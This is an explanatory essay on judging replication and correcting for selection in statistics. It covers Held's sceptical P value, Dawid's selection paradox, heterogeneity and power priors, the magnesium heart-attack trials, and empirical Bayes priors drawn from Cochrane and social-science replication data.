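The statistician Leonhard Held calculates how sceptical a person's prior would have to be for the first study to leave them unconvinced, rather than choosing a prior and calculating what to believe. He then checks whether the second study contradicts that prior. Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020) describe both steps in *The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size*.

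The first step is to find a normal prior, centred on zero, that is just narrow enough for the 95% interval after the first study to touch zero. For the running example's pilot, this prior has a standard deviation of 0.60. So it doesn't take much scepticism to find the pilot unconvincing. Even someone who thought there was a one in three chance of an effect larger than 0.6 in either direction would not be sure that the treatment helps.

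The second step is to check whether the larger study's estimate is higher than this mild sceptic would expect. Under the sceptic's prior, an estimate of at least 0.05 has a 47% chance, so the larger study gives them no reason to change their mind. Held's "sceptical P value" combines the two steps into one number, and small values mean that the second study has confirmed the first. In the running example it is about 0.3, well above the cut-off of 0.062 that Held and colleagues recommend and call the "golden level". They chose this cut-off so that a second study can confirm a barely significant first result only if its estimate is larger than the first.

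By every method, the larger study in the running example failed to confirm the pilot. The methods give different answers when the second estimate is small but clearly above zero. In one of Held and colleagues' examples, Pyc and Rawson's original study found an effect of 0.40 (interval 0.05 to 0.74) on a scale based on correlations. A replication about nine times as large found 0.15 (interval 0.04 to 0.26). Both results are significant, so the replication succeeded by the usual standard. But the estimate had shrunk by more than 60%, and the sceptical P value was 0.11, so it failed by Held's standard.

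Pawel and Held describe what goes wrong with the usual standard as the "shrinkage paradox". If a replication is large enough, some methods will declare success however small its estimate, as long as it is above zero. The problem affects both the rule that the two studies must be significant and the replication Bayes factor. These are the smallest estimates that a second study could report and still confirm the running example's pilot:

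| Method | 500 people per group | 50,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies significant | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Replication Bayes factor of at least 3 to 1 against zero | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Sceptical P value below the golden level | 0.48 | 0.47 |

An effect of 0.024 is about one-thirtieth of the pilot's estimate. The replication Bayes factor counts it as a success because the only rival hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero, which a study of 100,000 people can reject even when the difference is tiny. Held's method directly penalises the shrinkage from the pilot's estimate. Pawel and Held also propose a version that uses Bayes factors instead of P values, and it too avoids the paradox as the second study grows. That version can never give stronger evidence than the first study alone, so with this pilot it could not exceed about 3 to 1 whatever the larger study found.

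This strictness makes Held's method a poor way to decide what to believe about the treatment. A result of 0.40 in the larger study would have failed to confirm the pilot under the sceptical P value, even though it would be overwhelming evidence of a useful effect. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be "stubborn" in this way, and explain that it judges a claim of discovery and does not pool the evidence from the two studies. Its result can also change if the studies swap places, while a posterior stays the same. Held's method can be used to check whether the pilot's claim survived, but the updating formula is needed to estimate the size of the effect.

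### Whether to correct for selection as well

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian need not adjust the pilot's estimate for the winner's curse before updating on it. A posterior already takes the observed data into account, so in his words "no further adjustment for selection is required".

Suppose researchers run pilots of thousands of different treatments whose true effects follow the sceptic's prior. Among the pilots with an estimate close to 0.70, the true effects average 0.20. That average stays the same if the nonsignificant pilots are never reported, because every pilot with an estimate near 0.70 is significant. This selective reporting therefore doesn't change what the sceptic should infer from an estimate of 0.70.

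The algebra is equally short. Write π(θ) for the prior probability of a true effect θ, f(y | θ) for the probability of an estimate y if the effect is θ, and p(y) for the chance that a pilot with that estimate gets attention. Then

posterior ∝ π(θ) × f(y | θ) × p(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term depends on the estimate and not on the true effect. It multiplies every possible θ by the same number, and so it cancels.

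Senn (2008) checked this in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* by simulating groups of ten drugs. In half of the runs he picked one drug at random, and in the other half the drug with the highest result. According to the formula, the average true effect should be 0.2 times the observed one. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher results, a given result implied about the same average true effect however the drug was picked.

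The prior corrects the estimate from 0.70 to 0.20, so the result depends heavily on getting the prior right. In a later post, *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn explains that someone who adopts a normal prior with a known mean and standard deviation is claiming to know as much as if they had seen the true effects of thousands of treatments. To such a person, the results of the nine other drugs add almost nothing. But real researchers seldom know so much. Senn made the same point in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), writing that priors that carry little information about one effect are "infinitely informative about themselves".

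#### When the prior is flat

The argument fails badly for a reader who takes the pilot at face value. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 effects, most of them tiny, selected the 932 whose estimates stood out, and calculated 95% intervals. With the prior that had generated the effects, 95.3% of the intervals for the selected effects contained the true value. With a flat prior, the intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all 100,000 effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

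Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain why a flat prior doesn't correct for selection. When there is no selection, a flat prior is a reasonable way to express ignorance. But the winner's curse is severe only for small true effects, and a flat prior gives nearly all its probability to large ones. Using it under selection therefore amounts to assuming that no correction is necessary. Dawid accepted that the resulting answers are wrong, but blamed the prior rather than Bayes' rule.

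#### When the same treatment had several chances

Dawid's argument also assumes that each treatment gets one attempt. Senn's 2013 post gives a counterexample in which a researcher takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten sets of 20, and reports only the set with the highest average. A Bayesian who sees only that set has to allow for how the researcher chose it, because the nine unreported sets measured the same treatment.

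Yekutieli illustrates the difference with students. Their true ability varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an exam measures it with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1, and colleges admit those who score above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate that student's ability at 0.5. But if every student keeps taking the exam until they pass, even weak students eventually get in, so a passing score of 1 is much weaker evidence of ability and the best estimate is 0.10.

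In that second case, the posterior has an extra term:

posterior ∝ π(θ) × f(y | θ) / (chance of selection if the effect is θ)

If a pilot is selected for reaching significance, its chance of selection is its power. The pilot's power is 5% if the true effect is zero and 35% if it is 0.5, so dividing the likelihood by the power makes zero about seven times more plausible relative to 0.5. If several teams had piloted the invented treatment until one got a significant result in either direction, the sceptic's mean after hearing about that one pilot would be 0.12 instead of 0.20.

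Researchers disagree about which formula fits ordinary research. Yekutieli argues that Senn's drugs are fixed compounds with unchanging effects, so a Bayesian should correct even when picking the best of several different drugs. For two drugs with observed results of 0 and 2, the correction lowers the estimate for the better one from 0.40 to 0.16. Rasines and Young think it is often unclear which description applies, and recommend correcting to be safe. They add that uncorrected intervals are right on average over the prior but can be very poor for treatments with small true effects.

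Dawid's side has the better case if a treatment had one pilot with one result. Nobody reran the pilot until it succeeded, so dividing by the power corrects for reruns that didn't happen. The main uncertainty is usually whether other teams tried the treatment and didn't report it. If they did, the correction is necessary, but a reader seldom knows.

Hidden outcomes raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Suppose the pilot measured five outcomes that all reflect one underlying effect, with independent errors, and reported only the best. The other four must have been below 0.70, and taking that into account lowers the sceptic's mean from 0.20 to 0.16. If the five true effects were unrelated, no correction would be necessary. Senn's 2008 paper covers cases in between by supposing that similar drugs share a class effect. In one of his examples, the best drug has a result of 3 and the others average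 1. The estimate for the best drug is 2 if the drugs are unrelated, and about 1.3 if there are five drugs with the same true effect.

#### When the prior describes only the successes

A reader might build a prior from earlier treatments they have heard of. Most of those had significant results, which treatments with larger true effects are more likely to produce. If the reader uses the distribution of true effects behind significant pilots as their prior and then updates it on the new pilot, they count the advantage of large effects twice. In the running example, the mean after the pilot would be 0.30 instead of 0.20. A prior built from the published estimates would be worse, because those are inflated too. Statisticians have tried to avoid both problems by estimating priors from large trial databases and allowing for the missing results.

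Geneticists face a severe form of the same problem, because they test huge numbers of genetic variants and report only those that pass a very strict threshold. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*, prove that no formula can produce an unbiased estimate from a result that had to pass a significance test. Earlier corrections removed much of the bias but were very unstable. In one case, the follow-up sample size calculated from them ranged from about 500 to about 100,000, when the right number was 1,261. Xu and colleagues divide by the power, as in the formula above, and add a prior that allows for an effect of exactly zero. Their estimates vary less and do better than the earlier corrections when power is low.

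These choices make a large difference while the pilot is the only evidence:

| What the sceptic assumes about the pilot | Mean after the pilot | Mean after the larger study |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot, one outcome, prior covers all treatments tried | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Repeated pilots of the same treatment until one was significant | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Best of five measures of the same effect | 0.16 | 0.07 |
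| Prior taken from successful treatments only, with no correction | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The larger study brings the four answers to within 0.02 of each other. It has 25 times the pilot's weight, so a mistake about how the pilot came to our attention matters little, provided that the larger study's main result would have been reported whatever it was.

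## When the two studies may not share one true effect: magnesium after heart attacks

The larger study outweighs the pilot by 25 to 1 only if both estimate the same true effect, and they may not. The pilot's patients might have been sicker, its staff better trained or its dose different. The treatment could then have helped in the pilot and done little in the larger study, without either result being wrong. Statisticians call such differences in the true effect heterogeneity.

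### Adding the variation between studies

The usual model gives each study its own true effect and assumes that these effects follow a normal distribution around an average. The standard deviation of that distribution, written τ (tau), measures how much the true effects vary. A study's estimate can then miss the average effect for two reasons: chance error, measured by the standard error σ, and the distance between the study's own true effect and the average. Pawel and colleagues combine the two by adding their variances, so that

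precision of a study as evidence about the average effect = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

The rest of the updating formula stays the same. If τ is 0.1, the pilot's precision falls only from 10 to 9, while the larger study's falls from 250 to 71. If τ is 0.3, the precisions fall to 5.3 and 10.6, so the larger study gets only twice the pilot's weight despite having 25 times as many people.

These are the results for the sceptic, whose prior for the average effect has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

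| τ | Mean for the average effect | Chance that the average effect is above 0.2 | Chance that the effect in the larger study's setting is above 0.2 | Chance that the effect in the pilot's setting is above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one shared effect) | 0.07 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 14% | 1% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 27% | 1% | 79% |

The sceptic's best guess about the average effect hardly changes, but they become much less sure of it. With τ at 0.3, they give a useful average effect a higher chance than the 16% they gave it before either study.

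The last two columns matter more to most people than the average does. A doctor whose patients resemble those in the larger study can ignore heterogeneity, because that study measured the effect on such patients directly and precisely. A doctor whose patients resemble the pilot's has more reason for hope, but only if the two settings differ in a way that changes the treatment's effect.

Making the larger study even larger would add little evidence about the average effect. When τ is 0.3, its precision as an estimate of that average cannot exceed 1/τ², or 11.1, however many people take part, and with 500 people per group it is already 10.6. Anyone who suspects that true effects vary this much would learn more from several medium-sized studies in different places.

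### How much variation to assume

Two studies provide very little information about τ. The pilot and the larger study differ by 0.65, about twice the standard error of the difference, and a common formula then gives an estimate of about 0.4 for τ. But the winner's curse could produce the same gap without heterogeneity, so the gap alone is poor evidence of it.

The value of τ therefore has to come from elsewhere. Pawel and colleagues suggest asking an expert how much the change of place and population is likely to matter, or taking an estimate from systematic reviews or from projects that repeated one experiment at many sites. They also describe two ways to set an upper limit on tolerable variation, which give very different answers here. The first requires 95% of the true effects to fall within a range too narrow to matter, such as one 0.2 wide, which makes τ about 0.05. The sceptic's chance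 of an average effect above 0.2 is then about 5%.

The other way uses the convention in systematic reviews that heterogeneity is negligible if it makes up no more than 40% of the total variance. For a pilot with a standard error of 0.32, this allows τ to be as high as 0.26, and the sceptic's chance rises to 27%. The convention compares the heterogeneity with the pilot's own chance error, so the smaller the pilot, the more variation counts as negligible. Here, that would include variation larger than the smallest useful effect.

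### Discounting the pilot with a power prior

Someone who cares mainly about the larger study's setting can keep that study at full weight and discount only the pilot. The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, does this by raising the pilot's likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × (likelihood of the pilot's data)^α × likelihood of the larger study's data

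An α of 1 counts the pilot in full and an α of 0 ignores it. With normal distributions, α multiplies the pilot's precision, so an α of 0.5 makes its 40 people count as 20.

For the sceptic, halving the pilot's weight lowers the mean after the pilot from 0.20 to 0.12. After the larger study, the mean is 0.068 with the pilot at full weight, 0.057 at half weight and 0.045 without the pilot.

The discount is closely related to τ. The pilot's true effect may differ from the average, and so may the larger study's, which puts 2τ² between the two effects. As evidence about the larger study's setting, the pilot therefore deserves a weight of about

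α = σ² / (σ² + 2τ²)

where σ is the pilot's standard error. This gives 0.83 if τ is 0.1 and 0.36 if τ is 0.3. Choosing α is as hard as choosing τ, and someone who picks it after seeing that the studies disagree can get whatever discount they want. It is better to choose it from the differences between the two designs before looking at the results.

### Magnesium before 1995

Doctors faced these questions in the 1990s about magnesium as a treatment for heart attacks. In animal experiments, magnesium infusions limited damage to heart muscle and made dangerous heart rhythms less likely. According to *ISIS-4*, the 1995 report of the largest trial, eight small trials with about 1,000 patients in total had suggested that magnesium halved deaths. Many specialists thought this result probably exaggerated the benefit.

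The second Leicester Intravenous Magnesium Intervention Trial (LIMIT-2) then treated 2,316 patients and found about a quarter fewer deaths with magnesium. The P value was 0.04, and the confidence interval ran from a halving of deaths to almost no difference. The investigators had hypothesized that magnesium would limit the heart attack and prevent early rhythm disturbances, but the trial found no sign of either. They noticed fewer cases of heart failure only in retrospect.

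In 1993, an updated meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate trials) concluded that magnesium was an "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" treatment. It recommended introducing magnesium into practice without further delay, as Egger and Davey Smith (1995) recount in *Misleading meta-analysis*.

The Fourth International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-4) enrolled 58,050 patients with suspected heart attacks at 1,086 hospitals. It was 25 times the size of LIMIT-2, the same ratio as in the running example. Half of the patients received magnesium for 24 hours. Within five weeks, 2,216 of them had died (7.64%), compared with 2,103 of the others (7.24%). The odds of death were 6% higher with magnesium, and the 95% confidence interval ran from no change to a 12% increase. Magnesium also caused about 12 extra cases of heart failure per 1,000 patients. This null result was informative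 because it excluded even a small benefit among the patients enrolled.

### One null result and two pooled estimates

Higgins and Spiegelhalter (2002), in *Being sceptical about meta-analyses*, pooled 14 smaller trials and then added ISIS-4. They did this in two standard ways. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every trial has the same true effect and weights each trial by its precision. A random-effects analysis allows the true effects to vary and adds τ² to each trial's squared standard error, as in the formula above. These are the odds ratios for death, where a figure below 1 favours magnesium:

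| | 14 smaller trials | With ISIS-4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| Random effects | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the fixed-effect analysis, ISIS-4 wiped out a 43% reduction in the odds of death. In the random-effects analysis, the reduction was still 47%.

The results differ because the two analyses weight the trials differently. Odds ratios are pooled on a logarithmic scale, on which the standard error is about 0.03 for ISIS-4 and 0.15 for LIMIT-2. A fixed-effect analysis therefore gives ISIS-4 more than 20 times the weight of LIMIT-2, and over 90% of the total. A random-effects analysis adds the between-trial variance, τ², to each trial's squared standard error. The trials disagree so much that the estimated τ is roughly 0.45, which makes τ² about 0.2, much larger than the squared standard error of either trial. ISIS-4 therefore gets only about a tenth more weight than LIMIT-2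 and roughly a sixth of the total, and many tiny trials share most of the rest.

In random-effects pooling, a very large trial that disagrees with the others also tends to raise the estimate of τ, and a higher τ reduces the large trial's relative weight. The large trial then counts for less because of a disagreement that ought to cast doubt on the small trials.

Higgins and Spiegelhalter argue that neither analysis is appropriate once ISIS-4 is included. The fixed-effect analysis assumes one shared effect, but the results differ by far more than chance would produce. The random-effects analysis assumes that a trial's size is unrelated to its true effect, but the smallest trials had the most dramatic results. Because it gives those trials relatively more weight, the random-effects estimate was more favourable than the fixed-effect one even before ISIS-4. Higgins and Spiegelhalter then fit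 models in which the effect can depend on a trial's size or on the death rate in its control group, and warn that the answers can be sensitive to assumptions that look harmless.

The conflict persisted as more trials appeared. *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction*, a Cochrane review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2007), covered 26 trials and 73,363 patients. Its odds ratio for early death was 0.99 (interval 0.94 to 1.04) under a fixed-effect model and 0.66 (interval 0.53 to 0.82) under a random-effects model. Readers can take either figure as the answer, and in *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, reviewers who saw the same magnesium results reached opposite verdicts.

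### How sceptical a reader in 1993 had to be

Could someone have resisted the small trials before ISIS-4 reported? Higgins and Spiegelhalter found that a sceptical prior would have tempered the enthusiasm suitably, but only in combination with random effects. The reason is easy to see from the eight trials in the 1993 meta-analysis, which had 3,617 patients between them, including those in LIMIT-2. Suppose that a sceptic's best guess is no effect and that they see only a 5% chance that magnesium cuts the odds of death by more than a quarter. Their conclusions would be:

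| | Eight trials in 1993 | With ISIS-4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect, no prior | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.86) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.10) |
| Fixed effect, sceptical prior | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.94) | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.09) |
| Random effects, no prior | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.89) | 0.68 (0.46 to 1.01) |
| Random effects, sceptical prior | 0.82 (0.62 to 1.08) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |

The intervals for random effects are a little too narrow, because they treat the estimate of τ as exact.

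In 1993, only a sceptic who also allowed the true effect to differ between trials would have remained unconvinced. Two years later, that person hardly had to change their mind, while everyone who had assumed a shared effect had to reverse their view.

How sceptical a reader had to be to find the result unconvincing depended on the model. With random effects, it was enough to be 95% sure in advance that the odds ratio lay between 0.51 and 1.95. With a shared effect, a reader had to be 95% sure that it lay between 0.82 and 1.22. This is a stronger opinion, but not an eccentric one, given how much the best established treatments achieve. *ISIS-4* gives their benefits as about 25 early deaths avoided per 1,000 patients for aspirin, and 20 to 30 for drugs that dissolve clots. Its investigators expected about 8% of their patients to die within a month, so if magnesium halved that, it would save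 40 lives per 1,000, more than either treatment.

The investigators made a similar argument about P values. Another drug in their trial, captopril, belongs to a class that reduced deaths slightly in trials with 100,000 patients in total. That reduction was about three standard errors from zero, as was the one in the early magnesium trials, which had only 1,000 patients. The investigators thought it reasonable to trust the captopril result and distrust the magnesium one. The sceptical prior above supports this judgement. It leaves the captopril result nearly three standard deviations from zero but shrinks the magnesium result to about 1.8.

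### Were the small trials wrong, or only different?

People who were surprised by ISIS-4 thought either that the small trials had exaggerated magnesium's effect or that magnesium had worked in those trials' patients but not in ISIS-4's patients. If the second explanation were right, the larger trial's null result would be correct but of little help in deciding how best to use magnesium.

#### Missing negative trials

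Egger and Davey Smith looked for signs of exaggeration with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's estimated effect against its size. Small trials should scatter widely and large ones narrowly, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. The plot for magnesium had a gap where small trials with unfavourable results should have been. Their plot was symmetrical for streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for which two very large trials had confirmed the promising results of smaller ones.

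They first considered whether the meta-analyses had missed published negative trials. They searched specialist journals and papers in other languages by hand and found five more small trials, but all five favoured magnesium, two of them significantly. Selective publication therefore seemed more likely. Li and colleagues later searched the English and Chinese literature and also found no small negative trials, although they did not look for unpublished ones.

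Poor handling of data may have contributed too. Egger and Davey Smith describe a trial that first reported significantly fewer deaths from heart disease with magnesium, but the difference was no longer significant when the investigators analysed all patients in their originally assigned groups. One report of that trial counted 16 deaths from other causes within nine months, but a later paper covering 22 months counted only eight.

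A lopsided funnel plot is a reason for doubt, but it cannot prove that trials are missing, because small trials might also have larger true effects, for instance if they enrolled sicker patients. *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues, 1997) turned the visual check into a formal test, and the magnesium trials fail it even without ISIS-4. They would have passed in 1991, before LIMIT-2, because there was no sizeable trial to compare with the small ones. A symmetrical plot therefore offers little reassurance when all the trials are small.

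#### Late treatment and low-risk patients

Magnesium may protect the heart mainly when blood flow returns to the damaged muscle. Patients in LIMIT-2 started the infusion before receiving any clot-dissolving drug (*Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction*, 1994). Patients in ISIS-4 started it after the first hour or so of clot-dissolving treatment, and they entered the trial a median of eight hours after their symptoms began. Critics also pointed out that few patients in ISIS-4's control group died, which left less room for magnesium to reduce deaths.

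The trial was large enough for its investigators to check these ideas on subgroups bigger than all the earlier trials combined:

| Patients in ISIS-4 | Died with magnesium | Died without |
|---|---|---|
| Entered within 6 hours of symptoms (about 23,000) | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| No clot-dissolving drug (about 17,000) | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| No clot-dissolving drug, entered within 12 hours (about 9,000) | 10.3% | 10.5% |
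| Highest-risk fifth of those entered within 6 hours | 20.0% | 18.3% |

None of these differences was significant. The third row is probably the closest match to the early trials, because those patients had a similar delay and few patients in the early trials would have received clot-dissolving drugs. A halving of deaths would have been unmistakable in that group. Before the ISIS-4 result was known, LIMIT-2 had concluded that the effect of magnesium did not depend on the delay or on clot-dissolving drugs, which weakens the case for using either to explain the ISIS-4 result afterwards.

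The subgroups could not completely settle whether timing mattered, because they sorted patients by the time since symptoms began. The theory concerns when blood flow returned, which the trials did not report. Some laboratory work suggests that delaying magnesium until 15 to 45 minutes after blood flow returns is enough to lose the benefit.

### The MAGIC trial and the remaining doubt about dose

The Magnesium in Coronaries trial, or MAGIC, tested the idea that ISIS-4 had studied the wrong patients at the wrong time. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes the trial as designed to maximise any effect that magnesium might have (NHLBI's *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*). MAGIC enrolled 6,213 high-risk patients and treated them within six hours of their first symptoms.

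*Early administration of intravenous magnesium to high-risk patients with acute myocardial infarction* (2002) reports that 475 patients had died after 30 days with magnesium and 472 with placebo, about 15% of each group. The odds ratio was 1.0 (interval 0.9 to 1.2). For these patients, who were at twice the risk of those in ISIS-4, that rules out the one-quarter reduction in deaths that LIMIT-2 had found.

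MAGIC is stronger evidence against the explanations based on timing and risk than its size suggests, because it met the conditions under which proponents had said magnesium should work and found no benefit. The two large trials also got nearly the same result in rather different settings, which makes it less likely that the true effect varies as much as the random-effects analysis assumed.

The remaining difference between the trials was dose. Li and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.59 in the 17 trials that gave less than 75 millimoles in the first 24 hours, and 1.04 in the five that gave more. Results were consistent within each group, so dose appears to explain the heterogeneity. But ISIS-4 and MAGIC both gave high doses and nearly all the small trials gave low ones, so a split by dose is almost a split by size, and any bias in small trials would produce the same pattern.

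The line between the dose groups is also suspiciously fine. ISIS-4 gave 80 millimoles. Li and colleagues count 73 for LIMIT-2, which puts it in the low-dose group, but *ISIS-4* gives figures for the same trial that add up to 76, which would move it out of that group. The idea of an ideal dose came from an analysis of these same trials, so they cannot independently test it. Li and colleagues call it implausible that magnesium should save lives at a low dose and do nothing at a slightly higher one.

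They concluded that magnesium is unlikely to reduce deaths in patients treated early or late, or in those who also receive clot-dissolving drugs. They considered its effect still uncertain at low doses and in patients who do not receive such drugs, and advised doctors to use treatments known to work. They thought another large trial was unlikely.

The question of low doses has therefore never been tested directly. In 2021, *The Effect of Magnesium on Reperfusion Arrhythmias in STEMI Patients* pooled the few small trials in patients whose arteries doctors had reopened with a balloon. It found no benefit but had too little data for a firm conclusion. As late as 2024, *The role of magnesium in cardiac arrest* described magnesium's effect on the outlook after a heart attack as "still under debate".

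## What large collections of published trials show

The sceptics in the running example and the magnesium story chose their own priors, so anyone who doubts their conclusions can fairly question those priors. Large collections of trials allow a less subjective choice, because we can estimate from them how large true effects usually are compared with the chance error in the studies that look for them. Statisticians call a prior estimated this way an empirical Bayes prior.

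### A prior from 23,551 medical trials

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews collects the results of trials that reviewers have gathered on medical treatments. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, took the main result of 23,551 of these trials and divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. Their method relies on a simple relation:

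z = s + chance error

where s is the true effect divided by the standard error, as before, and the chance error has a variance of 1. Nobody can observe s for a single trial. Across thousands of trials, though, the variance of the z-values is the variance of s plus 1, so subtracting 1 leaves the spread of the true effects. The z-values fit a mixture of four bell curves centred on zero, and the subtraction works separately for each:

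| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z | Standard deviation of s |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

A trial's power depends only on s, so this distribution also gives the trials' power. The median is 13%, and only 12% of trials reach the 80% that planners usually aim for. If 80% power were common, at least a quarter of P values would fall below 0.0005, but only 11% fall below even 0.001.

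A trial can have low power even if its planners made no mistakes. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) point out in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* that planners choose a sample large enough to detect an effect that would matter to patients, and most treatments turn out to have smaller effects. Some trials also recruit too few people or have outcomes that vary more than expected.

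A result that is only just significant typically overstates the true effect by an estimated factor of 1.7. This is smaller than the exaggeration ratio of 2.9 for a trial known to have the median power of 13%. If only the P value of 0.05 is known, the trial may have had more power, and trials with more power produce more of the results near that threshold.

### The pilot seen as a typical trial

The pilot in the running example has a z-value of 2.2. If it were a typical Cochrane trial, the mixture above would lower its estimate from 0.70 to 0.46, and the chance of an effect above 0.2 would be about 80%. The sceptic, whose prior had a standard deviation of 0.2, reached an estimate of 0.20 and a 50% chance of an effect above 0.2.

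How much to shrink a pilot's estimate depends on which collection of trials is used. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the same method to placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large trials that drug companies usually run after earlier trials have gone well. In that collection, a just-significant estimate needs to be divided by only 1.15. This would reduce the pilot's 0.70 only to 0.61, but the pilot's treatment has not passed the earlier tests that a phase 3 drug has.

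| Source of the prior | Mean after the pilot | Mean after the larger study |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's own judgement | 0.20 | 0.068 |
| All Cochrane trials | 0.46 | 0.071 |
| Placebo-controlled phase 3 trials | 0.61 | 0.074 |
| None (the pilot at face value) | 0.70 | 0.075 |

The pilot fares better under the Cochrane prior than under the sceptic's, partly because of an assumption about sample size. Van Zwet and colleagues assume that s is unrelated to the standard error. Because the pilot's standard error is five times the larger study's, this implies that true effects are typically five times as large in studies of 40 people as in studies of 1,000. The median size of s in the collection is 0.84, which implies a typical effect of about 0.27 for the pilot and 0.05 for the larger study, although both tested the same treatment.

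This makes some sense, because researchers plan larger trials when they expect smaller effects. But they often keep a pilot small for lack of money, whatever effect they expect. Someone who thinks that treatments in pilots work no better than those in large trials should shrink the pilot's estimate more than the Cochrane prior does, and would end up closer to the sceptic.

### Allowing for results that never appeared

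A collection of published trials could also overstate treatment effects if disappointing results are missing from it. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, addressed this problem using 326,060 z-values from the abstracts of medical papers, where nonsignificant results are conspicuously scarce. They kept only the 247,447 values with magnitude at least 2.1 and assumed that, above that threshold, a value's magnitude did not affect whether it was reported. They then worked out which distributions of true effects could have produced the values they kept.

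This requires inferring the nonsignificant results from the significant ones, so the estimates are ranges. With almost no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, between 5% and 21% of studies have at least 80% power, a range that includes the Cochrane figure of 12%. A significant result was 7 to 25 times as likely as a nonsignificant one to reach an abstract. When Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on the Cochrane trials, they could not rule out a ratio of 1, and the highest plausible ratio was 2 to 3. Selective reporting is therefore a much smaller problem for the Cochrane prior.

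Their worked example, a trial of measures to clear the bacterium MRSA from patients, has almost the same z-value as the pilot. The trial reported 30% fewer infections, with an interval from 4% to 48% and a P value of 0.03. Shrinkage lowers the estimated reduction to about 20%. The chance that an identical trial would again be significant in the same direction is 31% to 33%, and the chance that the estimate has the right sign is 91% or more. Applying the same shrinkage to the pilot gives an effect of 0.44 to 0.47, which agrees with the Cochrane result.

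The assumption about selection can fail. If researchers calculate 20 results and report the largest, even very large z-values have been selected for their size, and the true effects are smaller than the analysis suggests.

### What nonsignificant trials looked like

About 71% of the Cochrane trials had a nonsignificant main result. Van Zwet and colleagues sorted all the trials by P value and estimated what usually lay behind each result:

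| P value | Estimate divided by true effect (median) | Chance that the sign is right | Chance that an identical trial would be significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.12 | 52% | 6% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.68 | 59% | 7% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.67 | 79% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1.74 | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1.56 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1.35 | 99% | 58% |

Estimates with P values between 0.05 and 0.5 overstate the true effect at least as much as those just under 0.05. Van Zwet and colleagues consider the term "winner's curse" slightly misleading because the overstatement doesn't begin at the significance threshold. Estimates very close to zero tend to understate the true effect, because few treatments have exactly no effect.

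They conclude that a nonsignificant trial often hides an effect that matters, and that a nonsignificant repeat doesn't show that the original finding was a fluke. This is right for typical trials, which are too small for the effects they study. The running example's larger study, with a P value of 0.43, would go in the third row of the table. A trial of 40 people with the same P value would go there too, because the table uses only the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so the confidence intervals are needed to distinguish the two.

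### How often a significant finding would be significant again

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, extended this kind of analysis to the social sciences and compared its forecasts with the results of actual replications. In their model, each study has a true effect, measured in standard errors, drawn from a distribution typical of its field. The study's estimate is this effect plus chance error, and the probability that a journal publishes the study depends on the estimate.

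They estimated these distributions for laboratory economics, for psychology, and for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, the fields of three large replication projects. They used only the original studies, and assumed that true effects and standard errors follow a particular family of curves (gamma distributions) and are unrelated to each other. The chance that a repeat of the same size will be significant in the same direction is then

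r = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − s)] φ(c − s) π(s) ds / ∫ φ(c − s) π(s) ds

where π(s) is the field's distribution of true effects, made symmetrical around zero, and c is the z-value of the original finding (1.96 for a P value of 0.05). The part in square brackets is the chance of success if the true effect is s. The formula averages it over all the possible effects, giving more weight to those that are common in the field and those that fit the original finding.

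| P value of the original | Economics | Psychology | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

An 80% chance requires an original P value of about 0.0001 or less. An original P value of 0.05 rather than 0.10, a difference that often decides whether people believe a result, raises the chance by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

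Other fields look a little better. Using more than 21,000 results from economics journals and fewer assumptions, Vu and Faridani put the chance of replicating a result with a P value of 0.05 at 34% in randomised trials and 43% to 50% in observational studies of cause and effect, which had far larger samples. In medicine, van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, found a chance of less than 30% for a P value of 0.05 and about 50% for 0.005.

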